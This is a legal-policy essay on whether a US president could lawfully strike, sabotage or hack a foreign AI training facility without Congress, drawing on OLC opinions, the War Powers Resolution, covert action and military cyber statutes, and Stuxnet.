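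He wrote that a country may act to prevent a situation in which "it will be too late to protect itself". But he added that a country ordinarily may not use force just to stop another from keeping missile bases or other arms, unless it has evidence that the other country is about to use them in an attack. He treated Cuba as an exception because of the Monroe Doctrine, the US policy since 1823 of keeping outside powers out of the Americas. In his view, other countries had accepted this policy for so long that it had become a regional rule of self-defense, under which the mere presence of some weapons could justify force.

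On Schlei's reasoning, a strike on a training site in Asia or the Middle East would be illegal without evidence of a coming attack. He also thought the United States would first have to go to the international organizations it belonged to, if there was time, and then use the least force that would work. He suggested that the president might disclaim any economic or political aim, which would be difficult if the United States were competing with the target to sell AI.

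Schlei also had to explain why the Soviet Union could not use the same argument against American missile bases near its borders. He answered that no regional rule like the Monroe Doctrine covered those countries, and that they needed the missiles because Soviet forces were aiming at them. If a president claimed a general right to destroy dangerous AI training sites, China could claim the same right against sites in the United States, and the president could not draw a similar distinction.

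Forty years later, Bybee quoted Schlei's broad principle in his own account of self-defense, but not the limit that Schlei had attached to it. He argued that modern weapons had changed what "imminent" means, and replaced a strict requirement about time with several factors:

- how probable an attack is;
- whether it is becoming more probable, so that the chance to prevent it may soon be gone;
- whether diplomacy is a practical alternative;
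- how much harm the attack would do.

Bybee concluded that even a relatively low probability of an Iraqi attack could justify force if the harm would be exceptionally great and there was little time to prevent it. He supported this looser standard with an unsigned October 1962 memorandum that called the secret missile bases in Cuba an "immediate threat", and he attributed the memorandum to the Office of Legal Counsel. The Office of Legal Counsel (1962), in an editor's note to one October 1962 paper on Cuba, doubts that the Justice Department wrote that paper. If that is the paper Bybee used, it is weaker support than he thought.

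Bybee's factors are uncomfortably easy to apply to fears about AI. Warnings about advanced AI often concern very large harm of unknown probability. Because Bybee set no minimum probability, almost any probability could seem sufficient to justify a strike if the possible harm is large enough.

The argument for striking early is also stronger for AI facilities than it was for nuclear reactors. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it was operating. Israel said a later attack would have spread deadly fallout over Baghdad. An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that its owner can copy to other computers. Once training is finished, destroying the site may no longer destroy the model. A lawyer who followed Bybee would therefore tend to favor striking early, when the government knows least about what the model will be able to do.

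Bybee treated weapons factories as a harder case than weapons ready to launch, because an attack is further away. He conceded that even the threat of nuclear weapons had not eliminated the requirement that an attack be imminent. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor. The United States voted for the resolution but said it objected only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means.

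Bybee thought Iraq in 2002 was different because since 1981 it had used poison gas, invaded a neighbor and ignored its disarmament obligations for more than a decade. The government in the example has no such record. Bybee also cited an International Court of Justice ruling that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain to occur. The court rejected Hungary's reasons for stopping work on a dam because the dangers were uncertain, and predictions about an unfinished AI model are likely to be uncertain too.

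Other lawyers used stricter definitions than Bybee did. A week before Bybee signed his opinion, William Haynes, the Pentagon's general counsel, cited the department's dictionary in *Legal Distinction Between Preemption, Preventive and Anticipatory Self Defense* (2002). The dictionary defines a "preemptive" attack as one based on "incontrovertible evidence" of an imminent enemy attack, and a "preventive" war as one a country starts because it thinks conflict is inevitable and delay would be riskier. The strike in the example does not meet even the second definition, because nobody has shown that a conflict is inevitable. A writer at Just Security called the Bush administration's reading of self-defense "untenable" and knew of no Obama official who had endorsed it.

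Uncertain intelligence had little effect on Bybee's conclusion. He reported that the intelligence agencies were concerned about Iraq's nuclear program, and that the administration "strongly suspects" Iraq had improved its biological weapons. He concluded from this that the president could find a high probability that Iraq would use such weapons again. The lawyers did not have to decide whether that finding was correct. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons.

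Bybee's list of precedents includes Bill Clinton's 1998 cruise missile strike on a factory in Sudan that, according to the US government, was producing materials for chemical weapons. The factory made medicines, and critics have disputed the government's evidence ever since. Bybee repeated the official description without mentioning the dispute. Evidence about an AI site would probably be worse, because satellites can show its size and power supply but not what an unfinished model will be able to do, and its developers may not know either.

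### Whether one night of missiles would be a war

A strike on the country without nuclear weapons would score low on nearly every factor in the second part of OLC's test. It would involve no ground troops, hit one target, last a few hours and would not be meant to change the government. The ships could fire from far away, and few people may be at the site at night. However, hospitals or other services might depend on the same computers or power lines.

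In the 2018 opinion, OLC cited *Bas v. Tingy* (1800), in which the Supreme Court distinguished a war between whole nations from an "imperfect war" limited to certain places, people and things. OLC did not claim that a president can fight every imperfect war without Congress, but it had already approved operations much larger than a strike on an AI facility. It would very probably approve the strike if officials advised that retaliation was unlikely.

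One complication is that the country might have a nuclear-armed ally with troops nearby, as Syria did with Russia. Another is that the country might rebuild the site or run a copy of the model elsewhere, so one night of strikes might not be enough. The 2025 raid on Iran is a good precedent for the size of the strike, but the United States was at war with Iran eight months later, partly over the same nuclear program.

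If the facility were in China, the number of missiles, the type of target and the planned duration would be the same. The important difference would be the greater risk of a larger war. OLC considers this risk. In 2018, it looked at how likely the Syrian operation was to escalate and what the military was doing to prevent that, and wrote that it did not judge the operation "based solely upon the contours of the first strike".

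Most of the precautions that US planners took to avoid a clash with Russia in the 2018 strikes on Syria would not work against China. In Syria, they could choose targets away from Russian soldiers, but any site in China is on the territory of the country that might retaliate, and a warning would give Chinese forces time to try to shoot down the missiles. The United States could still choose a narrow target, attack at night and tell Beijing that no more missiles were coming. But Chinese commanders would have to decide within minutes whether to believe this, and they might expect further attacks on their government or nuclear forces.

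OLC's usual wording is poorly suited to the risk of a nuclear exchange. OLC says that a war in the constitutional sense normally involves "prolonged and substantial military engagements", which describes Korea and Vietnam, but a nuclear exchange might be over in a day. OLC also considers the nature and scope of the fighting, so its test does not require the absurd conclusion that a president can risk a nuclear exchange without Congress because it would be short.

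A lawyer for the president would probably cite the Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal and Practical Consequences of a Blockade of Cuba* (1962). During the missile crisis, the office advised that John F. Kennedy could blockade the island "without further congressional action", although the Soviet bloc might regard a blockade as an act of war. So the office did not think that a risk of war with a nuclear power always required a vote in Congress. But Congress had passed a law on Cuba earlier that month, and a blockade gives the other side time to turn its ships around before any damage is done, which a missile strike does not.

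The hardest problem is deciding whose estimate of China's response should count. For Syria, OLC relied on a forecast from advisers it did not name. If it did so again, the estimate would come from agencies that work for the president who wants to attack. OLC's lawyers are not experts on Chinese nuclear policy, people outside the government could not check the forecast, and members of Congress might not see it. In June 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Senate Dems Demand Release of Legal Opinion*, Tim Kaine asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio why the administration would not let lawmakers review OLC's formal opinions on the Iran war.

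Much of the legal argument depends on the forecast. The law professor Steve Vladeck said that almost all of the Justice Department's arguments for earlier strikes relied on claims that the strikes were limited and unlikely to lead to a broader conflict (Berman and Cole, 2026, *Are Trump's strikes against Iran legal?*). He suggested that this might be a policy argument rather than a legal one. That goes a little too far, because any test based on the size of a war requires some prediction. But lawyers can't simply accept their client's prediction about another government's nuclear forces as fact.

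OLC's 2002 opinion also supports a stricter approach to the Chinese case. Bybee thought a low probability of enormous harm could be enough to justify using force. By the same logic, a low probability of nuclear war should be enough to require a congressional vote before a strike. OLC could answer that whether the country may defend itself is a separate question from which branch decides. But the argument for caution is stronger on the second question, because a mistaken strike could kill millions of people, while a vote would delay the strike and perhaps give up surprise.

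OLC's published test, on its best reading, would require a president to get Congress's approval before striking the Chinese site, unless an attack on the United States was about to begin. But OLC could still approve the strike without it. Its lawyers would have little left to decide if they accepted a forecast that China would not respond and asked only whether the president "could reasonably conclude" that the strike fell short of war, as T. Elliot Gaiser did for Venezuela.

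### Why existing statutes would not settle it

The War Powers Resolution would do little to restrain a strike that lasts one night. The duties to consult and report would apply, but the 60-day clock would not matter unless the fighting continued. The president's lawyers might claim that missiles fired from a safe distance are not "hostilities" because the two sides did not exchange fire. That argument would gain them little for a single night, and Trump reported both of his Syrian strikes to Congress. If China fired back, nobody could deny that there were hostilities, but the 60-day limit would come far too late to prevent a disaster.

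The 2001 AUMF would not authorize the strike either. Bybee wrote that it supported force against Iraq only if the president determined that Iraq had helped the people behind the September 11 attacks. The statute does not cover an AI company or a foreign ministry with no such link. Such an organization is not an associated force either, because it has not joined al-Qaeda in fighting the United States. The statute might cover a site that al-Qaeda was using, but a terrorist group is unlikely to run an AI facility this large.

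According to The Straits Times, the administration argued under international law that the 2026 attack on Iran continued an existing conflict. The administration could not easily make the same argument for a strike on a foreign AI facility, because the United States has no comparable history of fighting with most countries that have large AI sites.

### What Congress could pass in advance

Congress could authorize a strike before anyone knows whether a president will need one, as it authorized force in the Middle East in 1957. The law would have to be narrow. It could name one country, describe the kind of site, require the president to certify what the intelligence shows, and expire after a year. Presidents stretched the 2002 law about "the continuing threat posed by Iraq" to cover killing an Iranian general, and a law about "dangerous AI facilities" could cover far more, because ordinary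 companies use the same kinds of chips and buildings.

An authorization would strengthen the president's position. Bybee relied on Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which concerned Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's approval and weakest when he acts against its will. But an authorization may not limit a president who thinks he never needed it. In October 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel (2002) advised that the proposed law on Iraq was constitutional but unnecessary, and suggested that Bush say so when he signed it. Under that approach, if an AI authorization expired or did not cover a site, the president would rely on Article II instead.

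To prevent a president from ordering such a strike alone, Congress would have to prohibit strikes it had not approved. Caroline Krass's 2011 opinion on Libya for the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) gives such a ban some support, because she claimed that the president could act alone "at least insofar as" Congress had not specifically restricted him. The words "at least" leave open whether he would obey a restriction. OLC's 1980 opinion is firmer, accepting the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit "as a general constitutional matter" (JB 2011, *The 1980 OLC Opinion on the Constitutionality of the War Powers Resolution*). The Supreme Court's decision against a navy captain in *Little v. Barreme* also favors Congress.

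The 2002 opinion would be the president's best answer. In a footnote, Bybee wrote that Congress may not use conditions on spending to interfere with the president's powers over foreign relations and the military. He cited a 1996 opinion in which OLC concluded that Congress could not bar the Pentagon from spending money to place American troops under UN command. But the 1996 opinion was about who commands troops already on a mission, and the Constitution gives Congress a much stronger claim over whether to start a conflict, which is what a ban on first strikes would address. To keep that claim strong, the law would need an exception for stopping an attack that is under way or about to begin.

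The exception would be the weak point, because a president could say that the model was about to launch cyberattacks, or that the site was a military command center and not an AI facility. Congress could avoid the second problem by leaving AI out of the definition and banning any unapproved first strike on the territory of a nuclear-armed country, where a mistake would be most dangerous. The first version of the strike, against a country without nuclear weapons, would then remain legal under OLC's test unless Congress covered it separately.

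People who want to deter dangerous AI projects might object to a ban on strikes without congressional approval, because it would probably make the American threat less believable, at least for a surprise attack. But a threat to start a war with China without congressional approval may not be very believable anyway, and if Congress thought deterrence was worth the risk of war, it could authorize force.

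*How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (Finucane and Bridgeman, July 2026) called for firmer action by Congress in general. A specific ban on strikes against foreign AI facilities would be harder to evade than the War Powers Resolution, because it would not depend on the meaning of "hostilities" or on when the 60-day clock started. A president would probably veto the ban if Congress passed it as a separate bill. Congress might have a better chance if it added the ban to the annual defense act, as it did with the repeal of the Iraq authorizations in 2025, although Trump had much less to lose from that repeal.

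## Cyber and covert attacks on a foreign AI facility

A president might prefer to disable the AI site in the missile example without an open attack. Hackers could shut down its cooling or delete the unfinished model, or agents could blow up its power supply. One set of statutes governs covert action, which the CIA usually carries out, and another governs military operations in cyberspace. Both mostly specify who must approve an operation and which members of Congress are told about it, and neither requires a vote in Congress.

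### Covert action and the president's finding

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as activity meant to influence "political, economic, or military conditions abroad" when the government does not intend its role to be apparent or acknowledged. Secretly sabotaging a foreign AI facility fits that definition unless an exception applies. The Congressional Research Service (2019) says the rules also cover cyber tools used in a covert action.

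Before a covert action begins, the president must determine in a written finding that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency he can decide first, but he must write the finding within 48 hours. The finding must name every agency with a significant part in the action and say whether outsiders, such as a foreign intelligence service, will take part. No agency may spend money on a covert action without a finding.

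Congress first required presidential findings for covert operations in 1974. Chesney explains in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* that findings stop a president from claiming he never knew about an operation. Having to take responsibility in writing also gives a president a reason to let other departments look for mistakes first.

The president normally has to send the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", he may instead tell only eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. If he tells nobody in advance, the statute requires him to inform the committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase it does not define, and to explain the delay.

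Members who hear about a planned attack can object in private, and Congress can refuse to fund later operations, but the statute gives them no veto. It gives the intelligence committees a right to ask for the legal basis of a covert action, although agencies can withhold exceptionally sensitive material. The lawmakers who asked to see the Office of Legal Counsel's (OLC's) opinions on the Iran war could not cite a comparable statute.

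A finding cannot authorize anything that violates the Constitution or a US statute. So if an attack on a Chinese AI site would be a war in the constitutional sense, the president needs Congress's approval even to carry it out in secret. But only eight members might know enough to object. The provision that limits findings does not mention treaties, so a president who accepts William Barr's view of the UN Charter would not treat the Charter as a limit.

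### How Congress took military hacking out of the covert action rules

The covert action statute exempts "traditional" military activities, and for years government lawyers disagreed about whether hacking could qualify. According to Chesney, one side compared cyber operations with older military activities. The other relied on a compromise between Congress and George H. W. Bush's administration, under which the exemption covered operations that the military commanded and carried out, if fighting was under way or the government had approved planning for it.

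The line between attacking and spying was also unclear. A hacker who breaks into a data center to copy files can later use the same access to destroy it. *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (Watford, 2024) calls the usual division between traditional military activity and intelligence collection outdated because the two are hard to tell apart in cyberspace. A team could spend months inside an AI company's network under the rules for intelligence collection, and the legal category would change only when someone decided to do damage.

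In 2018 Congress settled most of the dispute in the military's favor. The negotiators who wrote the final bill complained that the Pentagon could get approval only for operations it was willing to conduct openly. The law, now in the U.S. Code as *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, counts a "clandestine military activity or operation in cyberspace" as a traditional military activity. The military can therefore carry out a secret cyber attack without a finding, even if the government plans to deny it.

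The president or the defense secretary must still authorize the operation, and it must serve one of several listed purposes. But the list includes operations carried out "as directed by the President or the Secretary". Chesney suspects that the list excludes nothing, since one of those two officials must already approve the operation.

The same statute affirms that the military may operate in cyberspace "short of hostilities", but states that it does not authorize specific operations or change the War Powers Resolution. It therefore determines which oversight rules apply to an attack on an AI site without authorizing the attack itself.

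### What Congress authorized against China and three other countries

Section 1642 of the 2019 defense act comes closer to advance permission. It lets US Cyber Command, the military's hacking headquarters, act in foreign networks on these conditions:

- the president and defense secretary, or their authorized deputies, determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the US government or people;
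- the response is "appropriate and proportional";
- its purpose is to disrupt, defeat or deter those attacks.

A president could probably make the required determination about China. In April 2020 a bipartisan group of senators complained to Cyber Command about hacking that they linked to all four countries. The purpose requirement is harder to meet, because destroying a training site whose model might be dangerous next year does little to stop current hacking. The argument would be stronger if Chinese hackers were already using the site, and "deter" is a broad word, but the attack would still have to be proportional to what China had done.

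Section 1642 applies only to the four countries it names. A December 2022 law covers any foreign power, but it also requires an ongoing campaign of cyber attacks, specifically against the US government or critical infrastructure. The host government in the missile example has not attacked anyone, so the president would have to rely on Article II.

The executive branch thinks Article II gives the president enough authority to order cyber operations without congressional approval. Ney (2020) explained this view in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*, a speech he gave to military lawyers as the Defense Department's general counsel. He said military lawyers analyze a cyber operation like any other operation, and he repeated the two parts of OLC's test. He concluded that a president may order cyber operations in defense of the country "even if they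 amount to use of force".

Ney also said that Congress had provided "ample authorization", so the president need not rely only on Article II. That claim is too strong for an attack on an AI site, given the conditions in section 1642 and the disclaimer in the general cyber statute. Chesney more carefully reads section 1642 as removing any doubt about the president's power in the cases it covers and leaving that power unchanged in other cases.

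Presidential directives determine how high in the government a decision must go. Under National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which became known in 2018, the president can delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for urgent cyber operations. Ney did not say how destructive those operations may be. If the president had delegated enough authority, the 2018 statute would allow a defense secretary to attack a major Chinese data center without asking the president, though it is hard to imagine one doing so. Executive Order 12333 makes the CIA responsible for covert action by default, so another agency can conduct it in peacetime only if the president specifically decides that it should.

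Congress replaced the covert action notices with reports to other committees. Under the U.S. Code, the defense secretary must notify the armed services and appropriations committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive" military cyber operation. An attack on an AI site would almost certainly qualify, because the definition includes operations against a country the United States is not fighting when there is a medium or high chance of political retaliation. The committees also receive quarterly briefings and an annual report. The armed services committees must receive notice within 15 days when the president delegates cyber authority or the secretary approves a plan under that authority. That notice could arrive before an attack, but only if the military waits long enough.

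### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the best-known case of malware destroying equipment, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It took over the industrial controllers that ran the plant's centrifuges, changed the centrifuges' speed so that they broke, and showed the operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, and outside analysts think Stuxnet damaged many of them. The malware also spread to computers far from Natanz, and security researchers discovered it in 2010.

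In 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times reported that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet as part of a secret program. According to the officials he interviewed, most of them unnamed, George W. Bush started the program and Barack Obama sped it up. Neither government has officially acknowledged the attack. The public record does not show whether either president signed a finding for it, which members of Congress knew, or what OLC advised.

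If Sanger's account is right, Stuxnet closely fits the definition of covert action, so there was probably a finding. The 2018 law would allow the military to run a similar operation today without one.

Stuxnet is an imperfect guide to an attack on an AI project. Data centers also depend on industrial controllers for cooling and power, and malware could use those controllers to damage the computers. But attackers might achieve more by corrupting or deleting the model and its backups, which would leave every machine intact. The gain may also be temporary. Iran kept enriching uranium after Stuxnet, and in 2025 the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

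### Whether a cyber attack can be "hostilities"

In 2011, according to news reports, the Obama administration debated whether to use cyberattacks in Libya. Opinio Juris' *Do Cyberattacks Fall Under the War Powers Act?* (2011) asked why this would be a hard legal question for an administration that had already decided drone strikes were not hostilities. The post suggested that the real dispute was probably over policy, such as whether to reveal what American hackers could do.

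The blog's point is difficult to answer under the executive branch's reading of "hostilities". The State Department's 1975 definition requires an exchange of fire, and Harold Koh's argument over Libya relied heavily on the safety of US forces. A hacker at a base in Maryland is safer than US personnel near the Libyan coast were. The War Powers Resolution also applies when a president introduces forces into hostilities, and the hacker has not been sent anywhere. Chesney thinks that, because of this emphasis on physical danger to Americans, a cyber operation on its own would not start the 60-day clock or require a report.

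The Pentagon's official position in 2011 was not entirely consistent. In a report to Congress that November, the Department of Defense (2011) promised to conduct offensive cyber operations under the same "legal regimes" as physical attacks. But it held that a cyber conflict on its own would not require Congress's involvement under the War Powers Resolution. The next month, Congress provided in section 954 of the annual defense act that offensive operations in cyberspace are subject to the resolution.

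Section 954 suggests that a cyber operation can trigger the War Powers Resolution, because Congress would otherwise have had little reason to mention the resolution. It does not settle the question, because the resolution's main duties still depend on whether there are hostilities. But the phrase "short of hostilities" in the 2018 law also suggests that some cyber operations amount to hostilities.

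Ney's speech also supports counting a destructive attack as hostilities. To decide whether a cyber operation is a use of force under international law, Pentagon lawyers ask whether the same damage would count as one if a missile or a mine had caused it. Malware that set fire to a data center would meet that standard. A government lawyer could reply, as Koh did, that whether an operation amounts to hostilities under the War Powers Resolution is a separate question. That reply is weak if the attack might start a war, because the 1973 House report counted some confrontations as hostilities before anyone had fired.

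Chesney warns that the executive branch's reading of "hostilities" depends on an "increasingly dated" idea of how the United States projects power, and that its logic is weakening if the risk of escalation is supposed to matter. In *Cyberattacks and the Constitution*, Waxman argues that almost all American cyberattacks are too minor to be exercises of war powers, but that the question becomes more serious as expected damage increases.

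The better reading is that malware starts hostilities when a missile doing the same damage would. But this rule might not cover an attack on the most valuable part of an AI project, because deleting a model may cause no physical damage, even though it could be a greater loss to its owner than the building. Jensen, in *Future War and the War Powers Resolution*, considers the terms "armed forces" and "hostilities" completely inadequate for cyber tools, and Healey and Wilson want clearer definitions of both.

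For an attack that ends in one night, the main consequence would be a report to Congress, which might become public. But Stuxnet worked over months, so a similar operation could pass the 60-day deadline before most members of Congress knew it existed.

### Malware, sabotage and missiles compared

The table shows how the ordinary rules apply to three attacks on the same data center, assuming OLC considers each too small to be a war in the constitutional sense.

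| | Malware used by the military | Physical sabotage by the CIA | Acknowledged missile strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must approve | The president or the defense secretary | The president, in a written finding | The president |
| Who in Congress must hear | Armed services and appropriations committees | Intelligence committees, or eight leaders | Leaders of both chambers |
| When | Within 48 hours after the attack | Normally before it begins | Consultation beforehand if possible, and a report within 48 hours |
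| What the public learns | Perhaps nothing, unless the malware spreads or someone talks | Perhaps that there was an explosion, but not who caused it | The attack itself, and usually the president's stated legal basis |

If the CIA used the malware, the rules in the sabotage column would apply. If soldiers secretly planted explosives, the 2018 law would not apply, because it covers only cyberspace. The raid would need a presidential finding or a convincing claim that it was a traditional military activity. The president would also have to report to Congress under the War Powers Resolution if combat-equipped troops entered the country.

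Under these ordinary rules, Congress has the least say over military malware, the only one of the three that requires neither the president's personal approval nor any effort to tell Congress beforehand. Secrecy then makes it hard for members to respond. A senator can publicly criticize the president for a missile strike and force a vote on further attacks, but a committee member who reads a classified notice about malware cannot discuss it openly.

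Covert sabotage is the only one of the three for which Congress normally has a firm right to be told in advance, despite its worse reputation for secrecy. But if the president withholds notice altogether, Congress might wait much longer than 48 hours, which would make sabotage the worst of the three for congressional notice. Even then, the president would still have had to put his decision in writing and would eventually have to explain the delay.

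Chesney would object to treating the military cyber rules as a loophole. Congress wrote them deliberately, over several years, and the committees that receive the notices have many more members than the group of eight. Lighter rules may also lead presidents to choose less dangerous attacks. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, Cyber Command disrupted Iranian systems while the White House was reportedly considering missile strikes. Chesney thinks the operation helped calm the crisis.

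That defense is convincing for small operations, but much less so for an attack on a major Chinese AI site. In its 2011 report, the Pentagon warned that the speed and anonymity of cyber operations make them easier to misinterpret. China might blame the wrong country, or mistake the malware for the start of a larger attack. Congress could require notice to the eight leaders before any military cyber operation meant to destroy equipment or an AI model in a nuclear-armed country. A ban on unapproved first strikes would also have to mention cyber operations explicitly, or a president could use malware instead of missiles without violating it.
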